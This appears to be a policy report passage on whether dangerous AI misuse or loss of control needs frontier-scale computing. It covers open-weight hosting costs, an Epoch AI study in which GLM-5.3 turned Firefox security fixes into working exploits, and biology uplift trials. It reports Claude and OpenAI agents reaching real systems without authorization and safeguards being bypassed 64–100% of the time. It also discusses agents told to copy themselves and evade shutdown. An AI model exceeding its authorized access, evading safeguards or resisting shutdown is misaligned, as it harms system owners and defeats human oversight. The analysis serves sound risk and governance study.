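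A private server is still a wasteful way to run a single agent. At 50 tokens a second, an agent writes 180,000 tokens an hour. On its own $66-an-hour server, that works out to about $370 per million tokens, roughly 25 times Moonshot's list price of $15. Hosting companies can charge less because many customers share each server. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* puts the cost of a busy server at about $0.10 per million tokens, counting both the tokens the model reads and those it writes. An attacker would need to run about 25 agents at once for a private server to be as cheap as the hosted service.

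The main reason to pay for a private server is therefore secrecy, since a company that hosts the model can record what its customers ask and close their accounts. Renting a server still involves a cloud company, but that company doesn't normally read what the model writes. The license isn't much of an obstacle either. TechInformed reports that Moonshot's conditions for businesses that sell access to K3 don't apply to internal use.

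### Models that fit on one graphics card

The cheapest private option is a gaming computer. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top consumer graphics card, has 32 gigabytes of memory. At half a byte per parameter, the card could hold at most 64 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because the model also needs working space. K3's files would fill the memory of 49 such cards.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one of these cards, which then cost under $2,500, matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier on general tests of knowledge and reasoning and in human ratings. It warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

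The lag is probably longer for hacking. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026), a conference talk by an enthusiast for running models at home, forecasts that one RTX 5090 graphics card will run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months, around the end of 2027. GLM-5.2 was about as good at short hacking tasks as closed models from February 2026, so the home computer would be almost two years behind the frontier. Nobody has shown a model small enough to fit on one card today taking over a company network.

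An attacker with a few thousand dollars can own a weak model outright or rent a strong one for a day or two. Neither requires anything close to frontier-scale resources. How much damage the attacker could do with either model depends on the other work an attack requires.

### Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested how far an open-weight model could get through that work by itself. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them to users. Security researchers call this delay the patch gap. Mozilla labels the fixes as ordinary improvements, but an attacker who recognizes one can work backwards to the flaw it repairs while everybody's copy of Firefox still has it.

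In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how they and four colleagues gave GLM-5.3 this task. The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. The same method could steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that researchers gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. It then worked alone to decide which changes concerned security, which flaws to use and how to combine them.

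GLM-5.3 built a working attack on all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. Each attempt could last up to 48 hours, and the fastest successful one took about 12. The attacks cost about $1,000 per version at hosted-service prices.

In one attempt, GLM-5.3 used a memory flaw to read and change data inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still blocked access to the visitor's files. The model diagnosed crashes, dropped ideas that failed and added stages until the attack worked. On the most recent versions, the published fixes were not enough, and GLM-5.3 also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which it rediscovered in every attempt. Epoch AI reported this flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159 on October 27. Similar attacks on later versions should therefore be harder, and Epoch AI has not shown that they still work.

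### What the researchers supplied

The $1,000 covers only the successful runs. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 in total on its Firefox work, including preliminary tests and experiments to build a realistic offline copy of the browser's environment. The researchers also knew about the patch gap and told the model to exploit it. They tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but such a hacker might not have thought of this approach or known how to set up a fair test.

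The $100,000 is roughly the cost of creating the capability, and $1,000 is roughly the cost of reproducing it. The main idea is now public, so the next person can start closer to $1,000. The setup doesn't carry over to every target, though. Epoch AI spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome and got no comparable result. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

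None of the companies hosting GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, blocked the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. In Anthropic's own simulated tests, simple tricks got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's experience supports the finding.

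Once the web page worked, a real attacker would still have to get people to visit it, and then turn the visitors' passwords and cookies into money or access without being caught. Reading files from thousands of computers would be a serious crime but not a catastrophe. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker would have to get from a stolen login to something like a power company's control systems, and Epoch AI didn't test that step.

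### Attackers who strike before the fix arrives

Working out an attack from a published fix used to be slow, so many users could install the update before an attack existed. Anthropic describes this as historically the step most limited by a shortage of experts. If a model can do it in 12 hours, publishing a fix may help attackers before it protects users.

Anthropic had already shown this with a closed model. Claude Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also built them from 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, where it had no source code. An attacker needs only one working attack, and if each fix had an independent 8-in-18 chance of yielding one, a batch of five fixes would yield at least one 95% of the time.

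Finding more flaws therefore also creates a risk for defenders. Fasano and colleagues credit Anthropic's early-access program for trusted defenders with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Each repair can show attackers how to break into computers that don't have it yet. Leaving the flaws unrepaired would be worse, since attackers with similar models could find them anyway.

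The usual precautions around security fixes protect users less than they did. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update slowly, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). This helps less if a model can work out the details from the code. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, shipping them faster, and not publishing several at once if an attacker could combine them. Firefox and Chrome have both moved to weekly updates. Updates to router software and phone operating systems often take weeks or months, and KIberblick reports that these systems worry Epoch AI most.

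Ament and colleagues show that a small actor can now do one skilled part of an attack for the price of a laptop, if somebody has already worked out the method. They make no claim about whether open-weight models favor attackers or defenders overall.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

GLM-5.3 could carry out every step of the Firefox attack using only a computer. In biology, a model can give advice and operate design software, but a person still has to obtain materials, keep cells alive, notice contamination and repeat failed steps. An attacker would also have to produce the weapon in quantity and spread it without the police finding out.

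Models look very helpful in tests that involve no lab work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as novices without. The novices with access also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available. But they did worse than the models alone, which suggests that the novices sometimes made the answers worse.

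In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this help carries over to a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and mid-2025 language models. The participants attempted harmless tasks, such as growing cells, that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic code.

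Four of the 77 people with models completed the core set of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have hindered people modestly or helped them a lot.

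The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The participants were also study volunteers, and someone planning an attack might practice for much longer.

### RAND's opposing view

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) think that safety tests of this kind give false reassurance. Many experts believe that making biological weapons requires tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Brent and McKelvey argue that this barrier is lower than it seems. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out difficult chemical syntheses to make a bomb,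 and to scientists' past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses.

Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024: ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. They report that all three gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from commercially available DNA. They conclude that such models could already guide a motivated user to a biological weapon.

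The disagreement is over whether accurate instructions are enough. Brent and McKelvey judged what the models wrote, but no novice tried to follow it. The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had newer models and mostly failed at the lab work, which is evidence against Brent and McKelvey's conclusion as it applies to ordinary beginners. But the Norwegian case concerns one unusually determined person, and an average over 153 volunteers is little evidence of what the most capable or persistent of them could do. An earlier RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without models, but some participants had trouble with refusals, which a model stripped of its safeguards would not give.

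The biggest gap in the evidence concerns people with some training, who already know how to hold a pipette, ask better questions and can tell when a model is wrong. In a 2026 Anthropic study of 33 biologists with PhDs, those with access to a model scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning a catastrophic biological scenario, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. None of the plans was fully workable. This study also tested only planning on paper, and no published trial seems to have measured how much models help experienced biologists in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues' trial also predates the coding agents that can now run biological design tools for their users. Repeating it with 2026 models and biology students would be more informative than testing absolute beginners again.

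### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows that a group can have money and scientists and still fail. By the mid-1990s it had tens of thousands of followers in Japan and Russia, and most estimates put its assets at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Its chief biologist had done graduate work on viruses, and it had several trained chemists. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo*, a history published by the Center for a New American Security, and found that the cult's biological program failed, while its chemical program was much more capable.

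The cult tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, with no confirmed victims. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of its Tokyo building, and neighbors complained about the smell. Geneticists later matched the bacteria to a nearly harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

The cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, a nerve agent. It built a plant to produce tens of tons, but the plant leaked and never worked properly. In June 1994 the cult released sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people. On March 20, 1995, its members attacked the Tokyo subway, killing 13 and injuring thousands. They had made the sarin for the subway attack in a hurry because they expected a police raid, and it was impure.

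A good language model might have prevented some of these failures. Using a harmless strain was a knowledge error that a well-informed adviser could have caught. The leaks at the plant were more like the problems T2 Laboratories had when it moved from a one-liter reactor to full-scale production. A model can advise on such problems, but people still have to build and run the equipment. A model would also have done little about the cult's haste or the police.

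Aum Shinrikyo could afford a chemical plant, so the price of a server for Kimi K3 would not have been an obstacle. In chemistry and biology, skilled people and a place to work undetected are harder to get than computing. Aum had both for several years and killed about twenty people with sarin, which shows that money does not necessarily lead to mass death. A future group might kill more, because better advice could remove some of the errors that kept the number down.

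### Recorded misuse

Small groups and individuals are already using AI in violent plots. Tech Against Terrorism, which ran the pilot test of 27 models, has counted more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. These involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths.

That is an average of just over two deaths per case, well below the mass death that counts as catastrophic. The attacks linked to AI also may not have depended on it, since someone who asks a chatbot about a target might have been able to carry out the attack anyway. Some attackers appear to use AI to prepare, but the count isn't evidence that it has given any of them the power to kill thousands.

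In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. Axios's brief account doesn't identify the attacker or describe any damage. The target might suggest a state rather than a small group. The case therefore shows that people are using freely available agents in serious operations, but not that a small actor can do so alone.

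Criminals are certainly interested. In June, Russian-speaking hackers were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The AI-assisted attacks behind the NCSC's November warning used only known weaknesses. No vital system failed in any of these cases.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is weaker evidence about the newest models than about older ones. Arrests and prosecutions often reveal what people did with AI months or years earlier. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights only at the end of August 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's in November.

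## Would an AI system beyond human control need frontier-scale computing?

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its developers never intended and people can't stop it. Being behind the frontier would be a bigger handicap for such a system than for a person misusing a model. The person supplies the goal and can make up for some of the model's weaknesses. A model a year behind the frontier may be good enough to attack a company that hasn't updated its software. A system beyond human control would have to make its own plans, find computers to run on, and keep going while companies and governments tried to shut it down, and they could use the best models available.

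The handicap would matter less for some kinds of harm. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that causing a pandemic mainly takes a certain absolute level of ability, so a system at that level could do it even if other systems were far ahead, unless the owners of those systems had used their lead to build defences. Byrnes doubts that they would, since governments and companies often fail to deal with dangers they already understand.

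### Byrnes's estimate from the human brain

An old idea in AI safety, associated with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a small team with very little computing could build a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within weeks. Most researchers now think this is unlikely, because progress in language models has taken huge data centers and thousands of people. Byrnes defends a version of the idea in *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"* (2025).

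The argument depends on a premise that most of the field rejects. Byrnes thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning the ability to figure things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He expects it to come instead from a new kind of learning algorithm, similar to the brain's, that somebody will probably discover within 5 to 25 years. The evidence that such an algorithm exists is the brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building it fit in a fairly small genome. With this same design, people learned to farm, do science and build rockets, although it evolved for none of these.

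Byrnes estimates the brain's computing in three steps:

1. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its cells.
2. Each synapse passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second in total.
3. At one FLOP per signal, the brain performs at most about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

Byrnes considers 10¹⁴ operations per second a generous upper limit on the computing needed to run the brain's algorithm, because programmers could run it directly without simulating the brain's cells. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but it would take far longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming computers, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations per second. In 2023 Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one RTX 4090 could run a system as good at science as the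 mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, once people had spent about three years refining the method.

Training would also be cheap if the system learned as efficiently as a child. Twenty years at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second comes to about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly one eight-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. At the chip prices and efficiencies that Denain and Wu assume, that much compute would cost between $75,000 and $350,000, which T2 Laboratories could have raised. Byrnes expects training to cost even less, perhaps $5,000 to $10,000 to rent ten H100 chips for a couple of weeks.

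If so, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system once the method was known. Byrnes also expects very little warning. He thinks going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of work and two years of calendar time, possibly much less. Such a system would also have plenty of hardware to spread to. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had at least 12 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, enough to run about 120 million systems at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each.

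### Objections to the estimate and the premise

Even if the algorithm exists, the hardware estimate could be too low. Byrnes adapted it from Joe Carlsmith's report for the funder Open Philanthropy, choosing low values from Carlsmith's ranges. Those ranges go up to 10¹⁵ signals a second and 100 FLOP per signal, which would give 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about the peak speed of 100 H100 chips.

Memory may be a bigger problem than speed. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores no more than 10 gigabytes of information, then raised this to 100 after considering people who have memorized thousands of books. But if each synapse needs its own place in memory, the system would need 10 to 100 terabytes, or the memory of 125 to 1,250 H100 chips. The researcher Jacob Cannell has argued for about 1,000 chips on similar grounds. A medium-sized company could still afford to rent that many, so a system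 of this size would be too large to run at home but wouldn't need frontier-scale resources.

The premise is harder to assess, because nobody has found the algorithm despite decades of work. Byrnes argues that a problem can go unsolved for decades and still turn out to have a simple solution. He compares the search to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. Byrnes also expects language models to remain ordinary research tools, like programming software. But if they do much of the research that leads to the new algorithm, the companies with the best models and the most chips will probably find it first.

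The most important objection, from a long critical reply below *Foom & Doom 1*, is that early versions of a new method are usually inefficient, so they would first become useful on very large clusters. The critic expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates a large part of AI research. A simple idea can also take a long time to perfect. The core of today's language models would fit in a 30-page guide, yet developing them took years of research.

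Byrnes replies that something specific would have to hold a new method back at the intermediate stage, and that nobody has identified what it would be. The critic answers that the amount of computing required would hold it back, since an early version might need 1,000 times as much as a human brain. The history of AI supports the critic, because chess and Go programs took years to improve from good amateur to world champion. Estimates of the brain's computing are better evidence about how little computing might eventually be enough than about who will first build an AI system beyond human control.

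### Research labour and computing

AI might also escape human control through a faster version of today's research, in which AI systems improve their own successors. Whether this needs a lot of computing depends on how research labour and experiments combine. Suppose a company has one unit of labour, L, and one unit of computing for experiments, E, and makes progress at a speed of 1. AI then multiplies the labour by 1,000 while the computing stays the same. Four simple production functions, which are formulas for how inputs produce an output, give very different results:

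| How labour and computing combine | Formula for research speed | New speed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is any use without more of the other | min(L, E) | 1 |
| Each is a poor substitute for the other | 2LE ÷ (L + E) | about 2 |
| Each is a moderate substitute for the other | √(L × E) | about 32 |
| Each can fully replace the other | (L + E) ÷ 2 | about 500 |

The first two rows describe a company where researchers can only learn whether an idea works by training a model with it, so a thousand times as many researchers would mostly wait for chips. The last two rows describe a company where good researchers need less computing, because they choose better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and waste less of each chip's capacity.

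Researchers don't know which row is closest to reality. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out by looking at how AI companies changed their mix of staff and chips as relative prices changed. Their findings were inconclusive, according to a later paper they co-wrote, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). One difficulty is that useful experiments may have to grow along with the largest training runs. If so, a fixed stock of chips allows fewer and fewer experiments.

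Faster research also isn't enough for runaway progress, because ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff or computing. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year recently, so companies have had to triple their effort annually to maintain the same pace. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to Epoch AI's general index of model ability. For AI to replace growth in staff and computing, those seven points would have to triple research effort by themselves, or raise it by about 15% per point.

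The actual figure so far seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that the company's models made them about four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when Anthropic released its first coding agent, so the reported productivity gain is about 9% per point, and the engineers probably overestimated it. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress isn't yet self-sustaining but that the effect of each point is growing.

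This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year, as Ho now guesses, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% estimate exceeds it. But research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold a year lately, which would raise the threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI said the share of its research computing used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

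OpenAI's figure also suggests why a small group would have trouble copying this process. Once AI does the research, the labour also needs chips, so somebody has to pay for the computing behind the extra 999 units of labour even in the table's last row. Better models also bring in revenue that buys more chips, which helps large companies most.

Spending more on AI agents that do research doesn't always help, though. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some cheap improvements, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors kept finding gains, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. A small group could afford the cheap ones, but it couldn't rely on agents alone for the rest.

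### If better methods need bigger training runs

Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest past gains in efficiency appeared only in big training runs, which makes runaway improvement on a fixed amount of computing less likely. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving A beyond 100 achieves nothing without more chips, so in this case an AI system with fixed computing could not keep raising its ability by inventing better algorithms.

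But they also give a reason to doubt that the past is a good guide. Developers had more and more computing power, so they looked for methods that suited large runs. An AI system limited to a few chips would have a reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as university researchers already do, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

Forethought adds that large experiments make good methods easier to recognize. In a very big run, even a badly built Transformer would beat the older design by a margin nobody could miss. On this view, more computing partly replaces a researcher's judgement, and developers with small budgets would overlook ideas that are obvious at the frontier. It could also mean that each increase in computing opens up new methods. In that case, past progress would be a poor guide to how fast a runaway would go if it began on far larger clusters than today's.

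For these reasons, self-improving AI is most likely to appear first at the largest developers, unless Byrnes is right about a new kind of algorithm. We can't infer from this how much computing a follower would need, because the follower could start from the finished system.

### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

The clearest real incidents so far come from frontier companies. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30 and later found a fourth, from January. In all four, a Claude model gained unauthorized access to someone else's real systems.

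Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four incidents to security tests built by the same outside partner. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards against hacking. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the incidents. A wider search of 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, found no others as serious.

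Neither company lost control of a model permanently. The Claude models had instructions to attack what the test presented as simulated targets, so these cases are weak evidence that the models had goals of their own. OpenAI's case is more worrying, because its models overcame barriers and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The incidents fit the pattern in chemical accidents, where a simple containment mistake can make an expensive operation fail. A small developer could make the same setup error and would be less likely to have the staff and computing to search millions of transcripts afterwards.

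### Why METR judged the risk low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions, partly because they probably lacked strong abilities they could use in secret. Anthropic also considered severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful goals that its tests had missed, very unlikely. Its safeguards were the last line of defence, but Anthropic called them only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if hidden misalignment affected everything a model did.

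METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was probably low. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

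If the risk is low only because models have limited ability, it will stay low only until the next big improvement. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, although the tasks were too easy to establish its limits.

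By November, METR was less sure how much margin remained. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the material METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. That precaution makes sense only if Anthropic believes rivals could use the information, so the company seems to think its lead depends on knowledge as well as computing.

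METR's reasoning is reassuring about open-weight models in the short term. If limited ability keeps Anthropic's models from causing a catastrophe, open-weight models several months behind them should be at least as limited. This reassurance weakens once frontier models are capable enough to be dangerous and depend on safeguards, because open-weight models will catch up in ability without the same protection.

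### Loss of control with open-weight models

Most plans for keeping AI under control assume that whoever runs the system wants to control it. A company can watch what its agents do, limit their access to the internet and shut them down. Once a model's weights are public, some people running it won't take precautions, and a few might tell it to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Some safety researchers argue that nobody has an equivalent plan for this situation.

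Critics give several reasons to worry more about the big companies. The most capable systems appear there first, so the first signs of danger should appear there too, and governments would have some time to react before open-weight models caught up. The owners of stronger, well-controlled models could also use them to find and stop weaker ones that nobody controls. Technical work on control has to assume a willing operator, since only a willing operator would use it.

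The first reply assumes that a company would report the danger and that others would then hold back their weights. Researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a sign of serious danger, and a company might keep quiet to protect its business. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an early attempt to deal with this problem. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from the agents they use internally. None of the Chinese companies that make the leading open-weight models took part.

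Open-weight models can also become more capable after release. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. In early 2025, researchers published a set of 1,000 worked examples that developers can use to cheaply train an existing model to reason at length before answering. A developer who found a model safe to publish in 2024 could not have tested it with this method. By the time people learn how to turn today's models into dangerous autonomous agents, those models will have been available for months or years.

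Running such a system on a large scale would still take a lot of hardware. One server that can hold Kimi K3 rents for about $11,200 a week. If each server ran 25 agents, 10,000 agents would need 400 servers, at about $4.5 million a week. The system would have to earn or steal that money without anyone cutting it off. A busy server might run more than 25 agents, and a smaller model would need less hardware. If Byrnes is right, each agent would eventually need only a gaming computer.

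## Should oversight depend on computing, company size or capability?

Current rules for overseeing dangerous AI determine whom they cover by the compute that went into a model, the developer's revenue, or what the model can do in tests. The compute and revenue criteria miss most of the companies behind the leading open-weight models and nearly everyone who modifies those models. Capability testing could cover both groups, but in the United States it depends on developers volunteering.

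### The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test these models for dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators presume that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. At the chip prices and efficiencies that Denain and Wu assume, a run of that size would cost between $12 million and $56 million.

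The presumption can be wrong in either direction, and the Act allows for both. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and it can argue that the model is exceptionally weak for its compute. The Commission explains how it will judge such arguments in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission won't exempt a model because of its safeguards, which makes sense for open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove.

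The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists criteria for this, including the number of parameters, the training data and the types of input and output.

The Commission's power to designate models matters a great deal for open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, one of the Qwen3 models and Kimi K2.5 each took between 4.2 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so all four were below the threshold. Unless the Commission designated them, their developers had none of the extra duties. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as Kimi K2 and may well have exceeded the threshold.

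Designation could miss some dangerous models, though. The European Commission says that the threshold for "high impact" will rise as the best models improve, unlike the danger levels in the companies' own frameworks. The developer of an open-weight model that can guide a novice to a known pathogen could therefore argue that the model no longer qualifies because it is a year behind the frontier.

Specialised models mostly fall outside these rules. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. It gives weather and chess models as examples that don't qualify. Evo 2 took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but it generates DNA sequences, so it probably doesn't qualify either.

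Somebody who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission chose a relative threshold so that the rule would treat large and small models alike, and it concedes that few modifications currently reach it. For Kimi K2.5, the threshold would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost $2.3 million to $11 million. Lermen and colleagues removed the refusals from a Llama model for under $200. The rule therefore covers a company that substantially retrains a model, but not someone who only removes its safeguards.

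Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a developer from the systemic-risk duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, open-source developers can skip some paperwork, but only if their model poses no systemic risk. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce all these duties with fines.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The law's text, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Anyone who trains one must publish a basic report about it and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The heavier duties, such as publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the company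 and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

The four Chinese models would have needed at least 17 times as much compute to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Even GPT-5 falls short, by Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Whatever it had trained, Z.ai would also have avoided the heavier duties because its 2025 revenue of $105 million was too low. Someone who fine-tunes another developer's model seems to become a frontier developer only if they use 10²⁶ operations themselves, although the law firm Cooley advises companies that fine-tune models to check whether they qualify.

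California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They added that these companies' models might pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future, which could require another law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions.

New York briefly had a law that went further. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if its own training run cost more than $5 million. Kimi K2.5's run would have cost between $7 million and $33 million, so it would have qualified if Moonshot had distilled it from a large enough American model. But regulators would have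 had to prove the distillation, and Chinese developers dispute such claims. The law's duties also applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models.

In March 2026 the state replaced these definitions with California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law drops the distillation rule, the cost tests and a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But its 72-hour deadline for incident reports is shorter than California's, and its fines for repeat violations are higher. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

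### A federal test of hacking ability

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, selects models by their hacking ability rather than by compute or revenue. Federal agencies must develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack and set a score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. They can also help choose which partners get early access.

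All of this is voluntary, and the order bars its use to create a licensing requirement. An open-weight developer can publish a model without telling anyone, and a Chinese developer has little reason to give one to American intelligence agencies before release. The tests also leave out biology. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that a classified threshold may limit transparency and let the government widen or narrow its reviews without public notice.

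| Rule | Trigger | Open-weight developers | People who modify a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | The leading Chinese models of early 2026 were below 10²⁵ | Normally covered if they use over a third of the original compute |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | The same models were far below 10²⁶ | Apparently covered only if they use 10²⁶ operations themselves |
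| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| US order of June 2026 | Classified tests of hacking ability | Covered if the model is capable enough and the developer volunteers | The same |

### Why lawmakers use compute

A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins because it has to reserve the chips months ahead. The Commission expects it to give notice at that stage if the total will exceed 10²⁵ operations. Capability can't be tested that early because the model doesn't exist yet. Compute also combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that lawyers can write into a statute.

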